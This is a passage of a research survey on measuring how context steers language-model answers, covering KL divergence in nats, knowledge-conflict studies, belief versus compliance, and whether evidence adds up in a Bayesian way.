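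Very small probabilities are hard to measure. Many commercial models are offered without token probabilities, so experimenters have to sample answers and count them. If the target never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability is probably below 0.003. That would mean a surprisal of at least 5.8 nats, but the true value could be 8 or 20. A single appearance would give an estimate of 6.9 nats. The target's surprisal is therefore hardest to estimate when the model strongly favours a default answer, which is where the theories make their most interesting predictions. The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters most in this case, as it did for KL budgets.

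Another difficulty is that when a model writes out hidden reasoning before it answers, the log odds of an answer depend on when they are measured. Suppose one in ten lines of reasoning ends in a vegan recipe, and each completed line makes its own conclusion 99.9% certain. The log odds of a vegan recipe are then about −2.2 before the reasoning starts and either +6.9 or −6.9 after it ends. The first figure describes what users will see over many attempts, but estimating it requires many complete runs. Reading the probabilities just before the final answer gives one of the other two.

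Some of these choices change which models and questions rank as harder to steer. If none did, choosing between them would be like choosing between miles and kilometres, and the particular figure would not matter much. The way the models pick tokens seems to matter less, since Cheng and colleagues found the same broad patterns whether the models always took the likeliest token or sampled at random.

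### Scores based on distance

Some researchers measure how far the answers move instead of using nats. Miehling and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves along a scale. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when a probability falls to zero. For a yes/no answer, their index is roughly the change in the probability of "yes". The table compares three changes that the index would treat as equal.

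| Change in the target's probability | Index | Shift (nats) | Evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.40 |
| 0.45 to 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 2.40 |

The first and last changes take the same amount of evidence, although the first shift is twice as large. The middle change takes less than a sixth as much evidence as either. The index's maximum also depends on the model's default. A model that starts at 0.9 can score at most 0.1 in the positive direction, even if one word is enough to make the answer certain.

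*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) instead measures how quickly a model's preference between two answers changes with steering strength. Researchers add a steering vector at several strengths, measure the gap between the model's scores for the desired and undesired answers, and fit a line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line. A model that strongly favours the undesired answer by default can have a steep slope, and so count as highly steerable, but still give that answer at every strength tested.

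In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) argue that any single scale hides side effects. They asked models to rewrite texts and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested point and the point the rewrite reached. They divide this error into two parts: overshooting or undershooting in the requested direction, and moving in directions the user did not ask for.

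In Llama-3.3-70B, the median error was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for random targets. Larger models matched the size of the requested change better, but side effects remained large. When asked to make a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal. Its error was 0.40 when a request combined changes that usually go together and 0.54 when it combined changes that usually don't, as in "harder to read but less formal". Measuring only one scale at a time would have made much of this look like successful steering.

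Chang and colleagues also had a model write several versions and kept the one with the smallest error. Choosing the best of four from Llama-3.1-8B gave a lower median error than a single attempt by any model they tested, including GPT-4.1, under any prompting strategy. Choosing among four versions can make any given text at most four times as probable, so the KL divergence from the model's usual output is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Better answers were therefore available at a small KL divergence, but rewording the prompt did not produce them. The selection relied on an exact measurement of the error in each version, which users rarely have.

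Whether a model counts as steerable can also depend on whether the score measures direction or position. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers asked 11 models to write mathematical proofs with more or less of a particular quality, such as simplicity. Nearly every model moved in the requested direction on every quality, so a score based on direction would rate almost all of them as easy to steer. But when all the models received the same instruction, their ranking stayed close to the original one for five of the six instructions, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.94. If a user wanted one model's proofs to be as simple as another's, giving both models the same instruction would often have moved both but left most of the gap between them.

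## Does a confident default cost more to move?

All three frameworks predict that a default is harder to change when the model is more confident in it. In the control view, changing it takes a larger shift, and in the Bayesian view, it takes more evidence. In the rational inattention view, a reader who is confident enough ignores the context altogether. Most tests of this prediction use *knowledge conflicts*, in which a document in the context contradicts a fact the model learned in training. The model's stored answer is the default, and the document's answer is the target.

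### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures in nats. The *persuasion score* of a context is the KL divergence of the model's answer distribution with that context from its average answer distribution over many contexts. The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score over those contexts, which equals the mutual information between context and answer. The persuasion score is similar to the shift, but it is measured from the model's average behaviour, as in rational inattention, rather than from its default without context.

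The researchers took 122 relations, such as "capital of", from a database of facts. For each relation they collected 100 entities, half real and half invented, and 600 short contexts. A third of the contexts were plain statements, a third were emphatic ("Definitely, the capital of ...") and a third were denials. They tested six Pythia models, which have no post-training and whose training text is public.

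In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes/no. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that appeared more often with their answers in the training text, though the rank correlation was only −0.23.

Part of this effect is arithmetic, because susceptibility cannot exceed the entropy of the average answer distribution across contexts. Each entity appeared in only six of the 600 contexts, so this average probably stays close to the default. A confident default therefore leaves little entropy to reduce. If every context moves the log odds of a yes/no answer by exactly one nat, up or down with equal chances, susceptibility is 0.11 nats for a model that starts at 50% and 0.005 nats for one that starts at 99%. The log odds move equally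 in both cases, so low susceptibility alone does not show that a confident answer takes more evidence to move.

Du and colleagues also tested whether persuasion scores are higher for contexts that lead the model to give the answer in the context than for contexts that leave its answer unchanged. The scores were significantly higher for 59% of open questions, but for only 34% of yes/no questions. The researchers suspect that words such as "not" and "definitely" push the model directly toward No or Yes.

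Another possible reason is that KL divergence measures the size of a shift but not which answer it favours. If a model gives Yes a probability of 60%, a sentence that raises this to 99% causes a shift of 0.46 nats without changing the answer. A sentence that lowers it to 45% changes the answer with a shift of only 0.05 nats. Later studies mostly count how often the model gives the document's answer, which avoids this problem but ignores shifts that don't change the answer.

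Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, compared how often models adopt a document's answer with how confident they are in their own. They altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. The three models that provided token probabilities used the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The effect was modest, with each rise of ten percentage points in confidence associated with a drop of 1 to 4.5 points in that rate, depending on the subject.

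The plausibility of the document's claim also mattered. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine. It switched to the document's figure when that was 30 mg (the correct dose) or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the figure was 3 mg or 300 mg. A Bayesian would do much the same, because an absurd dose is more likely to be a misprint than a real recommendation.

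### One sentence against a stored fact

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models. The study used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, in three equal groups according to the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. The most obscure group had 27 to 373 views and the most famous had 2,893 to 492,490. Five models answered the questions under several conditions, for a total of 9,970 calls:

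- In the baseline, the model saw only the question.
- In the single-document condition, one sentence stating a wrong answer came before the question.
- In the two-turn condition, the conversation began with the question and the model's own baseline answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the wrong sentence and asked again.
- In the own-knowledge condition, which used 100 of the questions, the user asked the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

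The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer, as a percentage of questions about obscure and famous subjects.

| Model | Single document: obscure / famous | After its own answer: obscure / famous | Own knowledge requested: obscure / famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 / 98.7 | 95.3 / 71.7 | 11.8 / 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 / 98.7 | 94.6 / 71.0 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 / 97.3 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
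| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 / 94.0 | 64.4 / 43.4 | 76.5 / 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 / 72.0 | 84.6 / 53.8 | 55.9 / 27.3 |

When given a single document, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time across all three groups, and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. Fame made almost no difference in four of the five models. Llama was the exception, partly because some of the wrong answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of a living American senator. These results are evidence against a threshold beyond which a model ignores a document that contradicts a well-known fact.

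After the models had given their own answers, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and famous facts became harder to override. Each increase in page views by a factor of about 2.7 lowered the log odds of following the document by 0.38 to 0.50. Claude's coefficient was −0.39, so going from 100 to 100,000 views lowered the log odds by about 2.7. These log odds describe how often the model followed the document across questions, not its probabilities on a single question, so they cannot be read as nats of evidence. Gemini's result was also fragile. Its rate fell by only 1.5 points between the obscure and famous groups, and the effect of page views was no longer significant when the analysis treated answers that matched neither source as a separate outcome.

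### The effect of having answered already

When the user told the model its earlier answer in the same message as the document, Claude still followed the document 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. The rates fell much further when the answer appeared as the model's own turn in the conversation. But only the two-turn prompt mentioned a disagreement, so the answer's position may not explain the whole difference.

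Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect more cleanly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude and measured its confidence from the token scores. A second message gave advice from another model and stated that model's accuracy. Gemma's first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". When the advice opposed that answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Showing the answer without any advice raised Gemma's confidence in it, although this added no information about the city.

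When the answer was hidden, the model almost always changed its answer after opposing advice if its confidence was below a certain threshold, and rarely did if it was above. The table compares the model's thresholds with those of a Bayesian who takes the stated accuracy at face value.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Evidence in the advice (nats) | Confidence above which a Bayesian keeps the first answer | Confidence at which Gemma changed its answer half the time | Log odds at Gemma's threshold |
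|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 3.18 |

Confident answers took stronger advice to change, as the Bayesian view predicts, but the advice had far more effect than its accuracy justified. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no evidence, yet disagreement from such an adviser was enough to overturn an answer the model held with 70% confidence. Across all accuracies, opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice changed it only 1.1 times as much. The same number of nats therefore had different effects depending on whether the advice agreed with the model.

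The figures in the last column also depend on how Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence. They divided the token scores by 3.3 so that confidence would match accuracy. With the model's raw probabilities, the thresholds would be 3.3 times as high, at 4.0, 8.1 and 10.5 nats.

### Fame, entropy and knowledge

Page views measure a subject's fame, not the model's confidence in a particular fact. A model may know a lot about a famous politician and still be unsure of his father's name. Without a document, the five models in the study of 450 questions answered 40% to 62% correctly, so there was often no correct answer for the document to displace. When the prompt restated Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the document 57% of the time if that answer was right and 83% if it was wrong. The other models showed no significant difference.

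A follow-up study, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), tried to measure confidence more directly by asking eight models 200 questions and having them rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Among obscure subjects, page views did not predict whether a model would resist the document, but the model's confidence rating did. Each extra point went with about 38% lower odds of following the document. However, the models gave these ratings after reading the document and reasoning about it, so the ratings do not show how confident they were beforehand. A model might have given a high rating because it had already decided to keep its answer.

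Entropy was also a poor predictor in *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), where the entropy of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.003 with how far a document moved them. This is weak evidence that confidence doesn't matter. The figure covers one model, Llama-2-7b, and only facts that change over time. The paper uses *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning so that differences in wording do not count. With ten samples, the entropy over groups could not exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but the reported averages are between 10 and 19. Long or unusual wording can still raise the score, because the formula averages the groups' surprisal using the probabilities of complete strings. The measure of movement also averages over token positions.

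Popularity had a correlation of +0.10 with movement in the same data, although Jeripity Venkata's study of 450 questions cites it as −0.10. The best predictor, with a correlation of −0.27, was how often editors had changed the fact in Wikidata, a public database. Llama-2 gave the document's answer for 78% of the facts that had never changed and 61% of those that had. This fits the control view, which bases the required shift on the target's surprisal rather than on entropy, because the replacement answers had a higher surprisal for the changing facts when no document was given. Going by entropy, one might expect the opposite result, since a model should be less sure of a fact that keeps changing.

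*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper that reviews this work, calls change over time a stronger and more consistent predictor than popularity. But in the study of 450 questions, the number of edits predicted nothing once the analysis included page views. Most of those questions were about films, books and music, and the count covered all edits to the subject's entry, not just those to the fact itself.

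Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on health, psychology and economics questions that all five had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. When shown realistic documents that supported a plausible wrong answer, the models adopted that answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Claude resisted more than the others. Ignorance therefore cannot explain most of the wrong answers the models took from the documents. But an 80% cutoff does not separate a model that is fairly sure from one that is almost certain, so the study cannot show how resistance changes with confidence.

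### Instructions matter more than fame

In the study of 450 questions, the instructions made the largest difference. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, every model almost always followed the document's wrong sentence. When the prompt asked for their own knowledge instead, the models followed the same sentence between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. Changing the instruction lowered the rates by 29 to 94 percentage points, whereas the rates for obscure and famous subjects differed by at most 31 points.

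Instructions do not fully control which source a model uses. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models with longer passages and multiple-choice questions. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it was told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its knowledge. Contradictions had little effect when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage.

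The wording of a claim also affects how persuasive it is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with up to 30 billion parameters on 3,462 false claims, expressed in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both affirmed the false claim and denied the true fact. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were among the more persuasive forms, while tentative statements and reports of someone else's belief were among the less persuasive.

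A Bayesian can easily explain the effect of authority, because a reference book is more reliable than somebody's brother. The effect of a command is harder to explain, because "Remember that" is not evidence that London is the capital of France. It does indicate what the user wants the model to assume.

### Evidence the model finds but does not use

In some experiments, a model can report what the context says and still answer as if the context were missing. He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) tested this with familiar expressions in *MWE-ECL*. A prompt might begin by describing a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, continue with up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, and end with "Riley spilled the beans". The model had to choose between the literal and the figurative meaning. They used a separate prompt to ask which scene the document had described, and a third without the scene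 to find the model's default reading.

When the default reading was wrong for the scene, all eight models identified the scene at least 98.9% of the time, but they chose the right reading between 80.6% and 100% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the largest gap, with 98.9% for the scene and 80.6% for the reading. When both questions were in one prompt, the model identified the scene every time but still chose the right reading only 90–92% of the time. The two other models tested this way had smaller gaps or none.

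Human annotators chose the intended meaning in every case, so ambiguous examples probably don't explain the failures. The failures are closer to Mu and colleagues' separate cost for using information that a decision maker already has. They don't fit a reader who ignored the evidence because reading it took too much effort. Most models still changed most of their wrong defaults, so the resistance is limited.

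Conversely, a model can give a document's answer while the stored fact remains available. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) tested models on questions they answered correctly on their own. With a wrong document in the context, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 8.2% of them correctly. That figure rose to 67.0% when the model first wrote notes on which of the document's claims it could confirm or contradict, and then answered with those notes available. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. The models evidently still had the stored facts but had not used them when answering without notes.

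### Belief or compliance?

A model might give the document's answer because it now treats that answer as true, or because it infers that the user wants an answer based on the document. A defender of the Bayesian view can use the second possibility to explain why confidence made so little difference in the single-document condition. On this account, the plain sentence before the question was very strong evidence about which answer the user wanted, even if it was weak evidence about the fact.

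It is possible to calculate how strong the factual evidence would have to be. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure of its own answer and the source is wrong once in 100 statements. There are N other possible answers, and both the model's doubt and the source's errors are spread evenly over them. The odds that the document's answer is right are then

[(0.001/N) × 0.99] / [0.999 × (0.01/N)] = 0.099,

or a probability of 9%. N cancels, so only the two error rates matter. For a Bayesian to accept the document's answer with 99% confidence, the source could make only about one error in 99,000 statements. An anonymous sentence in a prompt is hardly that reliable, so belief alone does not easily explain a rate of almost 99% on facts that a model knows this well.

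Pham Van and Tran apply the Bayesian sum to such conflicts, with a prior that reflects how often each source is right when the two disagree. The size of the disagreement adds almost no evidence about which source is right. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, between Llama's answers with and without wrong documents. It averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong. Measuring only the shift would therefore not show whether a user had corrected the model or misled it.

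Compliance requires much less evidence, because people who put a document before a question usually want the model to use it. Let s be the probability that the user wants the document's answer, and b the probability that the model would accept that answer if it were trying only to be correct. The document's answer then has a probability of

s + (1 − s) × b.

If s is 0.98, the predicted rate is at least 0.98 however sure the model is of the stored fact, which would explain the flat results with a single document. If the model's earlier answer and the announced disagreement lower s to 0.7, Claude's rate of 95.3% for obscure facts corresponds to a b of 0.84, and its rate of 71.7% for famous facts corresponds to a b of 0.06.

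But the same formula predicts poorly in the own-knowledge condition, where s should be near zero. It implies that Claude should follow the document about 84% of the time on obscure facts, but Claude did so only 11.8% of the time. The warning that the document might contain errors may also have lowered b, but assuming this means choosing a new value for b after seeing the result. If both s and b can change from prompt to prompt, the Bayesian reply can fit almost any pattern.

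Some behaviour is clearly compliance. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Gemma model told to prioritise the user adopted the user's suggestion on every factual question. Luo and colleagues also found cases in which a model pointed out the conflict but still gave the document's answer. More often, the models adopted the document's answer without mentioning any conflict. Only about a third of all responses pointed out the conflict, and those usually kept the stored answer. Silence is harder to interpret, because a model may have changed its belief, gone along with the user or failed to notice the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models noted conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their answers, so a model that doesn't mention a conflict in its answer may still have noticed it.

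An experiment to separate belief from compliance would have to vary the reliability of the document and the wishes of the user independently:

1. Choose facts that the model states consistently, covering a wide range of confidence, and record the default log odds of a wrong answer to each.
2. Put a document with that wrong answer in the context. Describe its source as right 60% or 99% of the time. Separately, tell the model that the user is either preparing a quiz on the document or checking facts for an encyclopedia.
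3. In some runs, ask about the fact directly. In others, ask a question that depends on it without repeating it. For example, after a document that credits another director with *The Dark Knight*, ask for a list of Christopher Nolan's films.
4. Say that the work with the document is finished and ask about the fact again, this time for an unrelated purpose.

If the document changed what the model believes, the model's answers should depend on how reliable the source is, and the change should carry over to related questions and last after the task ends. If the model was only complying, its answers should depend on the user's purpose and return to the default when that purpose no longer applies. Checking whether the change lasts is the most informative test, because a model that is only playing along with a false claim can also work out what the claim implies for related questions.

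Confidence should also affect belief and compliance differently. For belief, each additional nat of default log odds against the document's answer should take one more nat of factual evidence to overcome. For compliance, the relevant prior is over what the user wants. A clear instruction might then override a near-certain answer as easily as a doubtful one, and the probability of the stored answer would poorly predict how much context the user needs.

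## Does evidence add up?

Measuring evidence in nats is useful only if a user can add up the contributions. Suppose a model's default behavior is 4 nats away from even chances. A user with one sentence worth 1.5 nats and another worth 2.5 needs to know that the two together will bring the model to even chances, in either order. Bayes' rule guarantees this under certain conditions. Language models approximately match some of the sums the rule requires but differ greatly from others.

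### What Bayes' rule requires

Suppose two friends report whether a user is vegan, and each is right 80% of the time. A "yes" from one friend is four times as probable if the user is vegan as if they aren't, so it provides ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of evidence. If the friends answer independently, two yeses provide 2.77 nats and raise a prior probability of 0.1 to 0.64. A "yes" and a "no" cancel out. The order of the reports doesn't matter, because multiplying the odds by 4 and by 1/4 gives the same result in either order.

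Exact repetition adds no evidence. If the second friend copies the first, the second "yes" is certain after the first, whether or not the user is vegan, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If there is an even chance that the second friend is copying, the second "yes" has a probability of 0.9 if the user is vegan and 0.6 otherwise, so it adds ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats. Repeating an instruction, however, may add evidence by showing how much the user cares about it.

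The last requirement concerns text the model generates itself. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen two heads in three tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is then 3/5, or 0.6. If the Bayesian invents that toss using this probability and treats it as real, heads raises the prediction to 4/6 and tails lowers it to 3/6, so the average is still 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. An invented toss contains no information about the coin, so it must leave the prediction unchanged on average. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

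### Evidence for and against

Igoe and colleagues tested directly whether evidence adds up, using their biological hypotheses. They showed a model a supporting and a refuting result, both separately and together, and compared the combined shift in its belief with the sum of the two separate shifts. When Qwen3 answered without reasoning, the gap was 1.74 nats, enough to move a belief from 50% to 85%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities reduced the gap to less than 0.23 nats. A version trained as a classifier made more accurate forecasts than the others but still had a gap of 0.96 nats, so accurate forecasts do not guarantee that evidence adds up.

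In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) used whole passages as evidence. They paired questions with different kinds of evidence and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for an answer and a confidence rating. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on science questions.

| Evidence in the prompt | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67.0% |
| Supporting passage | 0.943 | 84.1% |
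| About half the supporting sentences | 0.928 | 77.0% |
| Conflicting passage | 0.827 | 57.2% |
| Supporting passage plus some conflicting sentences | 0.945 | 84.7% |
| Passage from another question | 0.714 | 53.0% |

Supporting evidence helped and conflicting evidence hurt, so a simple sum would put performance with the mixture somewhere between the two. Instead, the model did as well with the mixture as with the supporting passage alone. It may have recognised the conflicting sentences as false when the true ones appeared alongside them. In that case the sentences were not independent, and a Bayesian would not simply add them either. The 14-point drop in accuracy with unrelated passages is harder to justify, because those passages should have had no effect.

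The confidence ratings are a weaker test because they apply to whichever answer the model gave. On mathematics problems, conflicting solutions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. A Bayesian who switched to the passage's wrong answer could also become more confident, though Kim and colleagues treat confidence that doesn't fall as a departure from Bayes' rule.

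### Order and layout

Some order effects are small. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 contested yes/no questions and 15,058 web documents that argue for one side or the other. With equal evidence on both sides, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the confirming evidence came first. If this means 3.5 percentage points near even chances, the shift is about 0.14 in log odds. Igoe and colleagues' trained classifier was also biased toward early evidence, by 0.23 nats. Writing out reasoning reduced this kind of bias by about 0.12 nats in Qwen3, both before and after training.

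Coin flips produce larger effects, and in the opposite direction. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, first asked small open models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", using 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads. Telling models without post-training that the coin was biased had little effect, and they usually still gave heads a 60–80% probability. Example flips worked better. Three brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although 100 did not close the gap completely.

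A model can start from a bad prior and still add evidence correctly, so the researchers also examined the updates. They showed each model 100 coin flips, with a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and 25% for the rest. They then fitted a Bayesian rule that multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before counting each new flip. A γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The fitted values for eight models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

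Gupta and colleagues conclude that models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from poor priors. The fitted discounts make the first conclusion doubtful. Under this rule, all past flips together never count for more than 1/(1 − γ) flips, which is 11 for the highest fitted γ and 1.4 for the lowest. With a γ of 0.5, close to the 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two heads followed by two tails give heads a probability of 0.22, while the reverse order gives 0.78. A Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin would say 0.5 in both cases. The coin in their experiment did change halfway through, and a Bayesian who expected changes would also discount old flips. But the evidence from a flip would then depend on its age, so a user could not add up the flips without knowing their order.

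*Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that when a language model predicts an unknown function from a few measurements, the order of the measurements can change the model's final state. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, reaches the same final state whatever the order.

The layout of the evidence can matter more than its order. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, sixteen new coin tosses changed a model's next prediction when they appeared on a separate line labelled as new observations. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction did not change, and those of two Qwen models barely changed. Sixteen tosses given as a count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as the same tosses written out. Among newer commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary of 64 tosses 55–73% of the weight it gave the full record, while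 Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both close to the correct weight.

Delivering the evidence over several turns can also change the result. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 coin flips, either one per turn or all in a single prompt. The smaller models made visibly different predictions in the two formats. The difference shrank in larger models, but these often overshot, predicting heads with a probability close to 0 or 1 when the coin landed heads 25% or 75% of the time. In another test, about social conflicts, models sided with the user more when talking to the user than when reading the same evidence as an observer.

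### Counting the same argument twice

Naphade also tested repetition. Models first answered a question without documents, then received up to ten documents opposing their answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Changed answer: distinct documents | Changed answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: distinct | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
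| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over the cases where the model changed its answer. They are the clearest evidence that repetition itself had an effect. A Bayesian who recognised the paraphrases as copies would change at the first one or not at all, so the average would be 1. The observed averages of 1.67 to 2.24 mean that many changes came only after a repeat.

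The higher rates for paraphrases are less conclusive. The average question had fewer than five documents on each side, so the distinct documents may often have run out while the paraphrases continued to ten. With only one or two documents, distinct ones were more effective than paraphrases in Llama-3.1-70B. Naphade also left out the web addresses and dates, so the similarity of the texts was a model's only evidence that they shared an origin. A reader who believed ten people had independently reached the same view would be right to count all ten.

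Models changed their answers less often when the context already contained one document on each side. Repetition also had less effect, and in Llama-3.1-70B distinct documents became relatively more persuasive. With only two hypotheses, the opposing documents should cancel, and later evidence should have as much effect as before. But the extra stability is not necessarily an error, because a probability based on more evidence moves less when new evidence arrives, as with the coins of unknown bias.

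*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a way to train models not to count inherited reports as new evidence. But it needs someone to supply the links between each report and its source, and it does not discover hidden copying. Users also can't rely on asking the model which document mattered. Naphade compared the document Llama-3.1-70B named with the one whose removal changed the answer most, and the two matched on only 26% of 200 questions.

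### Drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on early models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models. They showed a model 50 coin flips and let it generate more, feeding each generated flip back into the context. They repeated this many times and compared the average predictions with those of a Bayesian.

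When the models generated 25 flips, most results were within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more common with 100 flips, which could be because lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

The models did worse on other material. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from context is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference in these models, but a statistically clear violation can be too small to matter to a user.

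But passing the test does not show that evidence adds up. Suppose the Bayesian who has seen two heads in three tosses counts every new toss double. An invented head now raises the prediction from 0.6 to 5/7, and an invented tail lowers it to 3/7, so the average is still 0.6. Halving the old counts before each new toss gives the same figures, so a model that discounts old evidence as quickly as those of Gupta and colleagues could also pass. The average drifts if heads count double and tails do not: 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.63. The test is therefore good at detecting unequal treatment of the two sides but can miss order effects.

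*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to written reasoning. The prior is the model's confidence at the start of its reasoning, and the posterior is its confidence at the end. If models that start at 70% finish at 80% on average, an observer could predict the rise from the starting point, which should be impossible if the models are Bayesian. The paper calls this systematic movement toward existing leanings *belief entrenchment*.

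### Agreement and criticism

A model's own earlier answer should also give it no new evidence. But in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, showing Gemma 3 12B its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 and made it less likely to switch answers.

Simple copying is unlikely to explain why the model changed its mind less often when it could see its earlier answer. When shown a wrong answer to an easy question about odd and even numbers, the model usually corrected it. The effect also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so the cause is not a preference for the context over knowledge from training. But the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the earlier answer to another model. The model then changed its mind 31.3% of the time with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. In the original experiment, the rates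 were 32.5% and 13.1%. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also stuck to their own visible answers.

But Gemma overreacted to opposing advice much more than to agreeing advice. Even when Gemma could see its own answer, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had, after adjusting for the boost from seeing it.

This imbalance breaks the martingale property. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and gets advice from someone who is right 70% of the time. The adviser will agree with probability 0.62, which should raise the model's confidence to 0.90, and disagree with probability 0.38, which should lower it to 0.63. The expected confidence therefore stays at 0.80, as the martingale property requires. When Gemma's answer was hidden, the measured effects were 2.6 times the proper size for opposing advice and 1.1 times for agreement. With effects of that size, the expected confidence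 in this example would fall to about 0.70, and advice would make the model less sure on average whether or not its answer was right.

A user who adds up nats would therefore need to know which side each piece of advice supports and whether the model's context includes its earlier answers.

### What a discount can repair

In the formula by Bigelow and colleagues, evidence grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples. The exponent α can have a Bayesian justification if the examples overlap in the information they provide. Suppose the errors in a set of measurements follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Ten measurements are then worth 5.3 independent ones, and 100 are worth 9.2. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with Bayesian updating. But the total in this example can never exceed ten independent measurements, whereas the formula's total keeps growing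 as long as α is less than one. Attributing a fitted α to overlap requires measuring the overlap separately.

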